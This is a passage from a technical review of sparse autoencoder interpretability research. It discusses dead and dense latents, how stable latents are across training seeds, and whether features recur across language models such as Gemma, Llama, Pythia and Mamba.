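Death rates from different groups are hard to compare because the groups test their latents on different amounts of text. *Llama Scope* counts a latent as inactive if it doesn't fire over 100,000 tokens, a hundredth of the amount that Anthropic and OpenAI used. If a latent fires on a share *p* of tokens, independently each time, the probability that it stays silent for *N* tokens is

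$$(1-p)^N\approx e^{-pN}$$

| How often the latent fires | Silent over 100,000 tokens | Silent over 10 million tokens | Silent over 20 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 tokens | 37% | Almost never | Almost never |
| Once in 1 million | 90% | 0.005% | Almost never |
| Once in 10 million | 99% | 37% | 14% |
| Once in 100 million | 99.9% | 90% | 82% |

A latent that fires once per million tokens would almost certainly count as alive at Anthropic or OpenAI, but usually as inactive in *Llama Scope*. In practice, a latent for a rare topic fires many times in one document and not at all in thousands of others, so the real chances of a latent not firing are higher than those in the table.

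*Llama Scope* considers around 10% inactive latents satisfactory and accepts that wider dictionaries may have more. The 10% is a training guideline that covers very rare latents as well as failed ones, so it is not evidence of a higher death rate than the 7% for GPT-4.

Lieberum and colleagues plot how often Gemma Scope's latents fire over about 20 million tokens, but they don't report what fraction are dead. Goodfire's figures for removed features don't give that fraction either, because they combine dead features with harmful ones.

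Even 10 million tokens may be too few to identify dead latents in the widest dictionaries. A concept at the frequency threshold for the 34M Sonnet dictionary occurs about once in 12 million tokens, so a latent that fired only on that concept would have about a 43% chance of never firing in Anthropic's 10-million-token test. Most latents also fire on related text, so the limited sample probably explains only part of the 65% of latents that never fired.

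The definition can also affect the dictionary itself. OpenAI's method sometimes applies an auxiliary loss to latents that fire less than once in 10 million tokens, which trains them to reconstruct what the other latents missed. Gao and colleagues therefore call once in 10 million tokens, in a sense, the minimum firing frequency, although the small weight on the auxiliary loss may let some latents fire less often.

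### Whether dead latents reflect the training method or the model

The evidence mostly suggests that dead latents result from the training method. However, their increase from 2% to 65% in Sonnet as the dictionaries got wider would also fit the explanation that a dictionary might have run out of features to learn.

OpenAI's tests on GPT-2 small are the clearest evidence, because they changed only the countermeasures and kept the language model, the width (2 million latents) and *k* the same. The share of dead latents varied enormously, so it doesn't depend on the model alone. The ReLU function that Anthropic used isn't the cause by itself either. Gao and colleagues trained ReLU dictionaries for comparison, and these generally had no more dead latents than the TopK ones. When training the ReLU dictionaries, they periodically reset dead latents for GPT-2 small, but for GPT-4 they instead increased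 the L1 penalty gradually over the first 5% of training.

The 34M dictionary seemed to lack latents for many of the London boroughs that Sonnet could name, even though about 22 million of its latents were dead. Templeton and colleagues expected that better training might reduce the number of dead latents.

The model and its training data probably still have a small effect on the death rate. A very wide dictionary needs examples of very rare concepts, and if the training text has too few, no initialisation can supply them. A low death rate also doesn't prove that a dictionary is good, because the auxiliary loss rewards a latent for reducing the remaining error, whether or not that error contains a concept. For comparisons between open and closed dictionaries, the number of live latents is therefore a better measure of size than the width, but it isn't a count of concepts.

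### Dense latents in GPT-2 and Claude

Some latents have the opposite problem and fire on a large share of tokens. Researchers usually call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Dense latents are hard to label because the passages they fire on often have little in common.

Sparsity limits how many dense latents a dictionary can have. If 50 latents are active on the average token, the firing frequencies of all latents add up to 50, so fewer than 500 latents can fire on more than 10% of tokens. *Llama Scope* aims to keep such latents below 2% of the total. But with an L0 of 50, they cannot exceed about 1.5% of the latents in its narrower dictionaries or 0.4% in its wider ones, so meeting the target does not show that training went well.

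OpenAI's paper describes dense latents in an appendix, but in GPT-2 small and not in GPT-4. Gao and colleagues looked at the densest latents in several dictionaries for layer 8 and kept finding the same ones:

- The two densest track position in the text. One fires more strongly later in the text, on about 40% of tokens, and the other fires more strongly earlier, on about 35%.
- The third, which fires on about 30% of tokens, has a very high value on the first token and small, apparently meaningless values elsewhere.
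- Another fires on about 20% of tokens, most strongly on repetitive text such as lists of dates or chess moves.

The top ten often included pairs of latents with nearly opposite directions, and the less dense latent in these pairs seemed uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues conjectured that the pairs were a symptom of "optimization failure", with one latent cancelling out the other's false activations.

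Anthropic's researchers had often assumed that dense features were noise. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined the ten densest features in a dictionary of 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku and found plausible interpretations for six. Many concerned grammar or punctuation, such as content words, commas, newlines and places where a sentence might end. The researchers were surprised that such features existed, because they would have expected feature splitting to break them up in a dictionary that large.

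Anthropic presents this result as preliminary, and it covers only ten features. The more detailed evidence about dense latents comes from open models, which reverses the usual order of replication.

### Retraining without the dense directions

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents come from the training method or from the model's activations. They trained a TopK dictionary on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B (layer 25) and found the subspace spanned by its dense latents, which is the set of all vectors that combinations of their directions can make. They then removed this subspace from the activations and trained a new dictionary on what was left. As a control, they did the same with the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents.

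The new dictionary had almost no dense latents, while the control still had many. This held for dictionaries of about 16,000 and 33,000 latents. Longer training did not remove dense latents, as their number levelled off early.

The experiment rules out that the training method would produce dense latents from any activations, but it doesn't show that each dense latent stands for something the model uses. The dense directions probably also account for more of the variance in the activations than the control directions do, and a training method that always assigns dense latents to the highest-variance directions would give the same result.

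### Why dense latents come in opposite pairs

Sun and colleagues also found that most dense latents have a partner pointing in nearly the opposite direction. To measure this, they compared each latent with every other latent and multiplied the cosine similarity of the encoder weights by that of the decoder directions:

$$s_i=\max_{j\neq i}\;\cos\!\left(w_i,w_j\right)\cos\!\left(d_i,d_j\right)$$

For a perfectly opposite pair, both similarities are −1 and the score is 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but the team checked for duplicates and found none. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Dense latents also tended to form opposite pairs in GPT-2 small and in both the TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma.

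The pairs have a simple explanation that doesn't require an optimisation failure. Latent activations can't be negative, so one latent can represent only one direction along a line. If the model stores a quantity that varies from −3 to 3 along a direction *u*, the dictionary needs one latent for *u* and another for −*u*. Exactly one of them is active whenever the quantity is clearly above or below zero, so together they fire very often. This fits *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), an earlier workshop paper, which reports that the two members of a pair never fire together.

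The workshop paper also reports that dictionaries trained from different random seeds find the same dense subspace but not the same individual latents. Sun and colleagues suggest this happens because dense latents are active together so often that many different sets of directions within the subspace would reconstruct the activations equally well. A single dense latent may therefore mix two of the model's own signals, even if the subspace as a whole is right.

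Anthropic did not find opposite pairs among its dense features for Haiku. The feature for tokens unlikely to end a sentence and the one for possible ends of sentences or clauses had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. This isn't a failed replication, because Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, whose directions describe what the MLPs add to later layers, and two features on opposite sides of a line need not have opposite effects.

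### What dense latents respond to

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents in Gemma Scope's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B into six types, using an automatic test for each. They studied the dictionaries with about 16,000 latents at each layer.

| Type | What the latent tracks | Test | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size | Sentence and paragraph types before layer 10; whole-text type throughout |
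| Context-binding | One of the current document's main ideas | Over 75% of the changes caused by steering go in the intended direction | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Parts of the activation with little direct effect on which token comes next | Over 20% of the encoder's weight lies in ten such directions | Last layers |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it promotes or suppresses most share a first letter | Dense only at the last layer |
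| Meaningful words | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Part of speech predicts firing with an AUROC above 0.75 | Early layers |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with that direction | Usually one opposite pair per layer |

The position latents make sense as dense features, because predicting a full stop always requires information about the rough position in the sentence. The paragraph latents did not respond to extra line breaks inserted within a paragraph, so they seem to track real paragraphs and not just newline characters.

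At layer 25, Sun and colleagues found 114 alphabet latents, 21 of them dense. One fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. Others are more specific and fire less often, such as one for tokens beginning with "br", which fires on 0.6% of tokens. The researchers interpret this pattern as feature splitting. The alphabet latents concern the token the model is about to predict, whereas the first-letter latents in the absorption experiments concern the token it has just read.

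Some of the nullspace latents control how confident the model's predictions are, although the tokens these latents promote are mostly uninterpretable. Before predicting a token, Gemma rescales the residual stream to a standard length. Suppose the part that determines the prediction has length 3, and a part at right angles to it, with almost no direct effect on the prediction, has length 4. The total length is 5, so after rescaling to length 1, the useful part has length 0.6. Without the other part, it would have length 1, so the scores of the possible tokens would be further apart and the model would be more confident.

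Sun and colleagues removed individual directions and measured the entropy of the predictions, which is higher when a model is less certain. Removing one nullspace pair lowered the entropy, and the effect was much smaller when they kept the rescaling factor fixed. The pair's activation was also strongly correlated with entropy on ordinary text. Nullspace latents made up 40% of the dense latents at layer 25, but some had a negligible effect on entropy, and the role of those latents remains unknown.

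The number of dense latents was stable through most of the model and rose in the last two layers. Their subspace also changed with depth. It stayed similar across layers 0 to 4 and across layers 10 to 22, then changed markedly towards the output. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents and think some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. Their classification covers one model and one dictionary per layer.

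### Latents whose meaning changes with the document

The context-binding latents are the most unusual type. Unlike Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge latent, which stands for the same thing in every text, they seem to take on a different meaning in each document. For example, one opposite pair in layer 12 separates facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

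Sun and colleagues used steering to test whether these latents influence what the model writes:

1. They gave Gemma 2 2B at least 400 tokens of a document and recorded the phrases on which each member of a pair fired.
2. They had the model continue the text normally, then once with each latent turned up. Before steering, they removed the pair's own directions from the activations. They then added the chosen direction at twice its earlier activation in the document.
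3. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each continuation was closer to the first latent's phrases or the second's, or whether this was unclear.

When steering changed the verdict, the change was in the intended direction 81.5% of the time for one pair in layer 13 and 76.5% of the time for another in layer 12.

For the highest-scoring pairs, the judge found 2% to 5% of continuations unclear when it compared them with phrases from the same document, and 53% to 80% unclear when it compared them with phrases from other documents. The researchers see this as a sign that the latents' meaning depends on the context, though they can't rule out that each latent has a fixed but very abstract meaning.

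The comparison between documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because a continuation shares names and topics with its own document and would probably be easier to match with phrases from that document even without steering. The changed verdicts are more convincing because both sets of phrases came from the same text. If the interpretation is right, no fixed label would describe these latents, and an automated description based on passages from many documents would be vague or wrong.

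### Whether density is an artefact

The opposing view is that dense latents are a sign of a badly chosen L0. Some evidence comes from dictionaries whose L0 is too high. If *k* is close to the number of dimensions, a dictionary can reconstruct activations well by learning the *k* directions with the most variance and using them on nearly every token. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, Gao and colleagues found that many latents became dense at a *k* of 512, with the first signs at 256, and that the latents were noticeably harder to interpret. Most open dictionaries have a far lower L0, so this effect can't explain the dense latents in Gemma Scope.

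*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reports that an L0 that is too low causes a different problem. A dictionary that can't use a latent for every feature present can lower its average error by mixing correlated features.

Suppose a feature with direction $d_0$ is present at strength 1 on a share *p* of all tokens, and on a share *q* of the tokens where a second feature is present. The dictionary has no latent for $d_0$, but its constant includes the average amount, $p\,d_0$. The best latent for the second feature therefore also includes $(q-p)\,d_0$. With *p* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.6, this lowers the average squared error on tokens where the second feature is present from 0.28 to 0.24. If the two features tend not to occur together, *q* is less than *p* and the latent includes a negative amount of $d_0$.

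Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found both kinds of mixing in artificial data with known features. In one experiment with two features active on average, a dictionary with an L0 of 2 recovered every feature. Another with an L0 of 1.8 started with the correct features, but training moved it away from them. In a larger experiment with 11 features active on average, an L0 of 5 distorted every latent, particularly those for common features. The trained dictionary still had a much lower reconstruction error than one with the correct features at the same L0 (2.73 compared with 4.88), so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that L0 is right.

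To estimate the right L0 without knowing the true features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly latent directions overlap with arbitrary activations. A latent that mixes many features overlaps with more activations. In Gemma 2 2B, the best L0 by this measure matched the one at which small sets of latents performed best on classification tasks. They conclude that most commonly used dictionaries have an L0 that is too low.

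This could plausibly explain some uninterpretable dense latents, since a latent that contains parts of many features could respond to many kinds of text. But the link to density is indirect, because the experiments with artificial data concern the directions of latents, not how often they fire. Lowering L0 also reduces total firing, which should limit the number of dense latents. Sun and colleagues found that changing the L0 or the width at layer 12 neither removed the latents for the main principal component nor added significantly more. Mixing also doesn't explain why other dense latents track measurable quantities such as position and entropy.

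The sparsity method also affects whether very frequent latents appear. Lieberum and colleagues found a cluster of them in Gemma Scope at every width from about 16,000 to 524,000. Other researchers had seen such clusters in TopK dictionaries but not in gated ones, which decide separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. Smith and colleagues point out that a penalty on L0 depends only on the average firing frequency, so two latents that each fire on 25% of tokens incur the same penalty as one that fires on 49% and another that fires on 1%.

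They therefore added a term that grows with the square of the frequency. In a simplified form, the penalty for a latent that fires on a share *p* of tokens is

$$p\left(1+\frac{p}{p_0}\right)$$

where $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes important. In dictionaries with about 131,000 latents for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, this removed most of the very frequent latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. Interpretability scores also tended to improve when the researchers weighted each latent by how often it fired.

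Dense latents may be meaningful even though they are easy to remove. With $p_0$ at 0.1, a latent that fires on half of all tokens has a penalty of 3. If ten latents split those tokens, each firing on 5% of all tokens, their total penalty is only 0.75. The new penalty therefore favours splitting a dense latent into several less frequent ones, whether it represents a real signal or noise. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility and are unsure whether researchers should remove dense latents at all.

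Some dense latents reflect real signals in the model. The evidence is strongest for those that track position, next-token letters and confidence, which researchers identified with measurements that don't rely on a written label. A poor choice of L0 may have caused the larger group that Sun and colleagues could not explain. Training dictionaries at many L0 values would test this directly, by showing whether the unexplained latents disappear while the identified ones remain. Gemma Scope 2 is less suitable for studying this question than its predecessor, because its training already penalises latents that fire too often.

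## Whether two dictionaries of the same model agree

Individual dense latents change when researchers retrain a dictionary from a different random seed. If other latents also change, comparisons between models become hard to interpret. Suppose a latent in Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has no counterpart in a dictionary for Llama. Llama may lack the feature, or the latent may depend on the seed and be missing from a second Sonnet dictionary too. Researchers therefore need to know how well two dictionaries of the same model agree before they compare different models.

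Most studies of this question keep the language model, the text and its order the same, and change only the seed, which determines a dictionary's starting weights.

### Matching latents across runs

Latent numbering is arbitrary, so latent 500 in one run has no special connection to latent 500 in another. Researchers instead pair latents across runs by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, encoder weights or both.

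The simplest method takes each latent in the first dictionary and finds the most similar one in the second. This allows several latents to have the same partner. One-to-one assignment rules that out by choosing the pairing π with the highest average similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\cos\left(d_i,\,d'_{\pi(i)}\right)$$

Suppose one run has latents A, B and C, another has X, Y and Z, and their decoder directions have these similarities:

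| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Suppose one dictionary has latents A, B and C, and the other has X, Y and Z. By decoder similarity, the closest latent is X for both A and B, and Z for C. All three similarities exceed the usual threshold of 0.7, so the dictionaries agree completely. One-to-one assignment instead pairs A with X, B with Y and C with Z. B's similarity is then 0.40, and agreement falls to two-thirds. Suppose the encoder weights give the same pairs, with similarities of 0.85, 0.35 and 0.55. If a match must reach 0.7 on both encoder and decoder, only A has one, and agreement is one-third.

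In real dictionaries, the choice between nearest neighbours and one-to-one assignment makes little difference, but the matching threshold matters far more. When Ghosh and colleagues compared two dictionaries for Qwen3-8B, 73% of latents matched at a threshold of 0.3 and only 18% at 0.7.

Two latents with similar directions may not fire on the same text. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* by correlating activations token by token in dictionaries for Pythia-70M. The median correlation was 0.90 for matched latents and at most 0.03 for the second-best candidates. In this small model, at least, latents with matching directions usually respond to the same tokens.

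### How much the seed changes

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the strict test, which counts two latents as shared only if the encoder and decoder both pair them, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. They trained TopK dictionaries with about 33,000 latents on the output of an MLP in Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens. Two runs shared 42% of their latents. For dictionaries with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

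Training more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these latents were hard to describe, but some were clear. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in the other run fired on fragments of words. A single run can therefore miss a concept that another run would capture.

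Overlap fell as dictionaries got wider or had more active latents per token, and rose with longer training. In GPT-2, dictionaries with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. This helps explain why Leask and colleagues found a 94% match between GPT-2 dictionaries of equal width. Those dictionaries were also narrower than the ones Paulo and Belrose tested.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They trained dictionaries with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-160M and chose the settings that gave the best agreement across three runs. With TopK, the average decoder similarity after one-to-one matching was about 0.80. 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58, and a language model rated the descriptions of these pairs 8.3 out of 10 for similarity in meaning. Pairs with a similarity below about 0.11 scored 1.7.

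Agreement was higher for latents that fired more often, with an average similarity of 0.51 for the rarest and 0.96 for the most frequent. Researchers need very wide dictionaries to capture rare concepts, so agreement is probably weakest for the concepts where Anthropic's 34M dictionary adds the most.

Song and colleagues found TopK dictionaries more consistent than ReLU ones, while Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionary had many latents that rarely fired, which lowered its average consistency. ReLU was more consistent in the comparisons at similar sparsity, so TopK's advantage may depend on the settings.

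Song and colleagues support their case with a theorem. If the data are exactly sparse, the reconstruction is perfect and the training set covers enough combinations of features, all successful runs must give the same dictionary. Real activations don't meet these conditions, since even the best dictionaries leave an error. They also show with artificial data that excess width lowers agreement. A dictionary with 160 latents for 80 true features matched those features with an average similarity of 0.95, but two such dictionaries matched each other at only 0.77. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which leaves out the 80 surplus latents when comparing a dictionary with the true features but includes them when comparing two runs.

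### Unstable latents and the subspaces they share

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports a much larger experiment on individual latents. The researchers trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a *k* of 64. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs, so two runs should share about 75% of their latents under this looser test. The researchers called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%.

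The sparsity method made a large difference:

| Method | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

ReLU dictionaries were the most stable but reconstructed activations less well. JumpReLU, the method used for Gemma Scope, was more stable than TopK at the same reconstruction quality. Even with longer training, on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of TopK latents were still unstable.

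Dictionary width had a less consistent effect than in Paulo and Belrose's work. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the stable share fell from 56% to 48% as TopK dictionaries grew from about 16,000 to 66,000 latents. At layer 4 of Pythia-160M, it rose from 42% to 63%.

Switching off stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than switching off unstable ones. The researchers removed random groups of each kind, taking four times as many unstable latents because those fire less often. Unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling. Their descriptions included the word "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents. A typical unstable latent fires on words starting with "Tor", and a typical stable one fires on phrases like "so as to".

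The main directions spanned by the unstable latents in a dictionary from one run also account well for the unstable latents in a dictionary from another. The researchers suggest that the runs often find the same region of activation space but divide it differently.

They tested this idea on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and 20 lay in a single plane. Dictionaries trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the other 20 recurred only about 25% of the time. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane can be combined to produce every other vector in it, so the data only loosely constrain where the latents point.

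This shows that the mechanism can work, but real unstable latents are far less confined. In GPT-2, they spread over the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable latents. The researchers don't claim that shared subspaces explain every unstable latent.

### Similar performance with different latents

Two dictionaries can perform equally well and still have different latents. In the October 2026 study by Ghosh and colleagues, dictionaries trained on little data came close to the 500-million-token references in reconstruction, but most of their latents failed the strict matching test against those references. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

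| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: strict match | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

A latent has the "same partner" when its encoder and decoder, matched separately, both match the same latent in the reference dictionary, however low the similarity. Such a match is weak evidence that the two latents represent the same concept. In one pair, the latent from the small run fired on the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while its partner fired on mathematical formatting and LaTeX code.

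Both latents in that pair were number 2782 in their dictionaries, and the numbers were also identical in another of the three examples that Ghosh and colleagues print. Since numbering is arbitrary, this would almost never happen by chance, so the runs probably began from the same weights. That would make them easier to match than runs with different seeds.

The study doesn't compare two dictionaries both trained on 500 million tokens, so some of the mismatch may come from ordinary variation between runs, which more data would not remove. The results still show that good reconstruction is no evidence that a second run would produce the same latents.

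### Evidence of agreement and ways to increase it

*Llama Scope* offers some evidence that different sparsity methods give similar dictionaries. The researchers matched each latent in a TopK dictionary for layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B with the most similar latent in a ReLU dictionary of the same width. The similarities were well above those between random directions, which is again a weak test. The paper doesn't report how many latents passed a threshold such as 0.7, so the result shows that the two dictionaries are related but not how many latents they share.

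Changes to training can also raise agreement between seeds. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) require the dot product of each latent's encoder weights and decoder direction to equal one, $w_i\cdot d_i=1$. For an activation that is *f* times the decoder direction, the encoder then returns *f* plus its constant term. In ordinary training, many latents have a dot product near zero, and these tend to be hard to interpret. The constraint made dictionaries with about 65,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B more similar across seeds and almost eliminated dead latents. Brzozowski and Chung also warn that another method, which ties latents to examples from the data, seemed stable only because its runs shared the same initialisation.

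Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Similarities between these dictionaries may therefore overstate how well independent runs would agree. The repeated runs in Gemma Scope 2 use different seeds, so they are better suited to measuring that agreement.

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M. The share of live latents that passed the strict test across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, the penalty disabled about 90% of the latents, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in one setting. At the reported percentages, the number of shared latents would still have risen from at most about 330 to roughly 600. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from the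 smaller effective size, but they did not train an ordinary dictionary of that size for comparison.

A more direct approach is to combine several runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* pooled the latents from several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief retraining, the new dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. The drawback is the compute needed for the extra runs, which would be considerable for a dictionary as wide as Anthropic's.

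### What this means for reports based on a single run

The Sonnet and GPT-4 latents that Anthropic and OpenAI describe come from one training run at each width. A latent's number identifies it only within its own dictionary. If either company retrained a dictionary with a new seed, the same number would refer to a different latent, and some of the original latents would probably have no close counterpart.

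The open results don't give a reliable estimate of how many of the companies' latents would reappear in a second dictionary of the same model. Anthropic used ReLU with an L1 penalty, the most stable method in the GPT-2 comparison, but its widest dictionary has 256 times as many latents as the one for Llama 3 8B. OpenAI used TopK, and its GPT-4 dictionary is 128 times as wide as the Llama dictionary. The latents the companies chose to present may be more stable than average, since stable latents tend to be easier to describe.

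Some findings from a single run hold despite this instability. If amplifying a direction makes Sonnet write about the Golden Gate Bridge, that is a fact about Sonnet, whether or not another run would find the same direction. Claims about what a dictionary lacks are less secure, because a second run might have found latents for some of the London boroughs missing from Anthropic's 34M dictionary.

Disagreement between dictionaries can also make a replication fail. Suppose an open model had the same features as Sonnet, and each latent had a 30% chance of recurring in a new run, as in the Llama comparison. A single open dictionary would then lack a counterpart for 70% of Sonnet's latents, and after five independent runs about 17% would still be missing ($0.7^5$). At the average recurrence rate of 75% from GPT-2, one run would miss a quarter.

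A company could estimate which of its latents are stable without training a second dictionary. Lim and colleagues predicted stability from six measurements of a single dictionary, including how often a latent fires and how close it is to its ten nearest neighbours. For Pythia-70M, the six measurements together gave an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for firing frequency alone. Closeness to neighbours was the best single predictor. They had expected isolated latents to be more stable, but latents in crowded regions recurred more often.

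The predictor worked almost as well on larger Pythia models, up to 410 million parameters. On GPT-2, it scored 0.77 after the researchers rescaled the measurements for that model, but did worse than chance without rescaling. They tested it only on TopK dictionaries with at most about 16,000 latents, so anyone using it on Sonnet's dictionaries would first need to check it against at least one repeated run.

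## Whether different models share features

Researchers call the recurrence of features in separately trained models universality. If it holds, a finding about Gemma or Llama is more likely to also apply to Claude. The agreement between two dictionaries of the same model limits how much agreement researchers can find between different models.

### Anthropic's evidence from two one-layer models

Bricken and colleagues compared two dictionaries of 4,096 latents, each trained on a different one-layer transformer. The transformers differed only in their random seeds.

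Cosine similarity doesn't work for this comparison, because each model has its own arbitrary axes. The team instead compared when latents fire. They ran both models on the same tokens and, for each latent in the first dictionary, found the latent in the second whose activations correlated with it most strongly:

$$r_i=\max_j\;\operatorname{corr}_t\big(f_i(t),\,g_j(t)\big)$$

Here $f_i(t)$ and $g_j(t)$ are the activations of the two latents on token *t*. The median latent had a best correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the models' neurons. The comparison slightly favours latents because each latent had 4,096 candidate matches and each neuron only 512.

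Two latents that fire together could still have different effects, so the team also compared their logit weights, which measure how much a latent raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. The logit weights agreed much less than the activations did. A latent for Arabic script had an activation correlation of 0.91 with its partner but a logit-weight correlation of only 0.23. For two latents that fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE, the activation correlation was 0.98 and the logit-weight correlation was negative. Both latents strongly promote the full stop that follows the abbreviation, but their weights on other tokens are mostly interference. When the team looked only at the token that actually came next, latents that fired together tended to help predict the same tokens.

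Bricken and colleagues called agreement between two such similar models "the most minimal version of universality one could hope for". They suspected many features were universal in a deeper sense, because studies of other models had reported similar ones, including detectors for base64, hexadecimal and German text. But they found no clear counterpart to the emotion neurons reported in models that process both images and text.

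### Strong and weak universality

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) uses an existing distinction between strong and weak universality. Under strong universality, models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out a computation. Under weak universality, models learn to do similar things but may do so in very different ways.

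Lan and colleagues test a claim about the feature space as a whole, which is that two models arrange their features similarly even if the individual directions differ. Suppose a second model is identical to the first except that a rotation *R* has turned its residual stream. Each direction $d_i$ becomes $Rd_i$, so the cosine similarity between a feature and its counterpart could be anything. But the angles between features within each model are the same:

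$$(Rd_i)\cdot(Rd_j)=d_i\cdot d_j$$

Two models arrange their features similarly if, for example, "king" is as close to "queen" in one model as in the other. A study can find this similarity without showing that the models have all the same features.

### A transformer compared with a Mamba model

Anthropic's experiment changed both the language model and the dictionary, so either could explain why the median correlation was 0.72 rather than 1. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) separated the two effects and also tested a change of architecture. They compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention and instead carries information forward in a state that it updates at each token. Both models use the same tokenizer and were trained on The Pile.

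The team trained dictionaries with 24,576 latents on every layer of a Pythia model and a Mamba model. For each Pythia latent, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the best match over a million tokens of web text. They repeated the search with a second Pythia model and with a second set of dictionaries for the first.

| Where the team looked for matches | What differs from the original | Average best correlation |
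|---|---|---|
| New dictionaries for the same Pythia model | Dictionary seed | 0.81 |
| Dictionaries for a second Pythia model | Language model's seed, and the dictionary | 0.76 |
| Dictionaries for Mamba | Architecture, language model and dictionary | 0.74 |

The correlation was 0.74 between Pythia and Mamba latents, compared with 0.81 between latents from different dictionaries trained on the same language model. Most of the apparent difference between the two architectures therefore seems to come from the instability of dictionaries. The Mamba comparison was slightly favored because Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, which gave each Pythia latent twice as many candidate matches as in the same-model comparison. Matching latents usually sat at a similar relative depth in the two models. Neurons showed almost no similarity between the architectures.

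Simple latents matched best. More than 30% of Pythia latents had a Mamba match with a correlation above 0.95, and pairs with correlations close to 1 typically fire on single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. More complex latents mostly had best matches with correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and latents whose best correlation was below about 0.2 were usually uninterpretable.

This makes the average weaker evidence for shared concepts. Heap and colleagues found that dictionaries for random networks also contain many single-token latents, so two models could match on such latents without having learned anything similar. Wang and colleagues did not include a random network in their comparison.

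The two models compute some predictions in a similar way. If token A was followed by token B earlier in a text and A appears again, both models tend to predict B. They do this by storing information about the two tokens together and retrieving it later. In Mamba, however, the information about B enters the running state one position late, at the token after B. This fits weak universality better than strong universality, because the models use a similar procedure but implement it differently.

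### How similarly models arrange their features

Lan and colleagues compared dictionaries for pairs of Pythia, Gemma and Llama models. They paired latents by activation correlation, as Anthropic had done. They then removed pairs that fired mainly on punctuation or spaces, pairs whose top tokens shared no keyword, and cases where several latents had the same partner. About 20% of the pairs usually remained.

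The team then measured how similarly the two models arrange the remaining latents, using two scores:

- **SVCCA** (singular value canonical correlation analysis) reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions and looks for combinations of those dimensions that correlate across the paired latents. It largely ignores stretching as well as rotation.
- **RSA** (representational similarity analysis) measures the distances between latents within each model and checks whether the two sets of distances rank in a similar order. Stretching one model's space changes the distances, so this is a stricter test.

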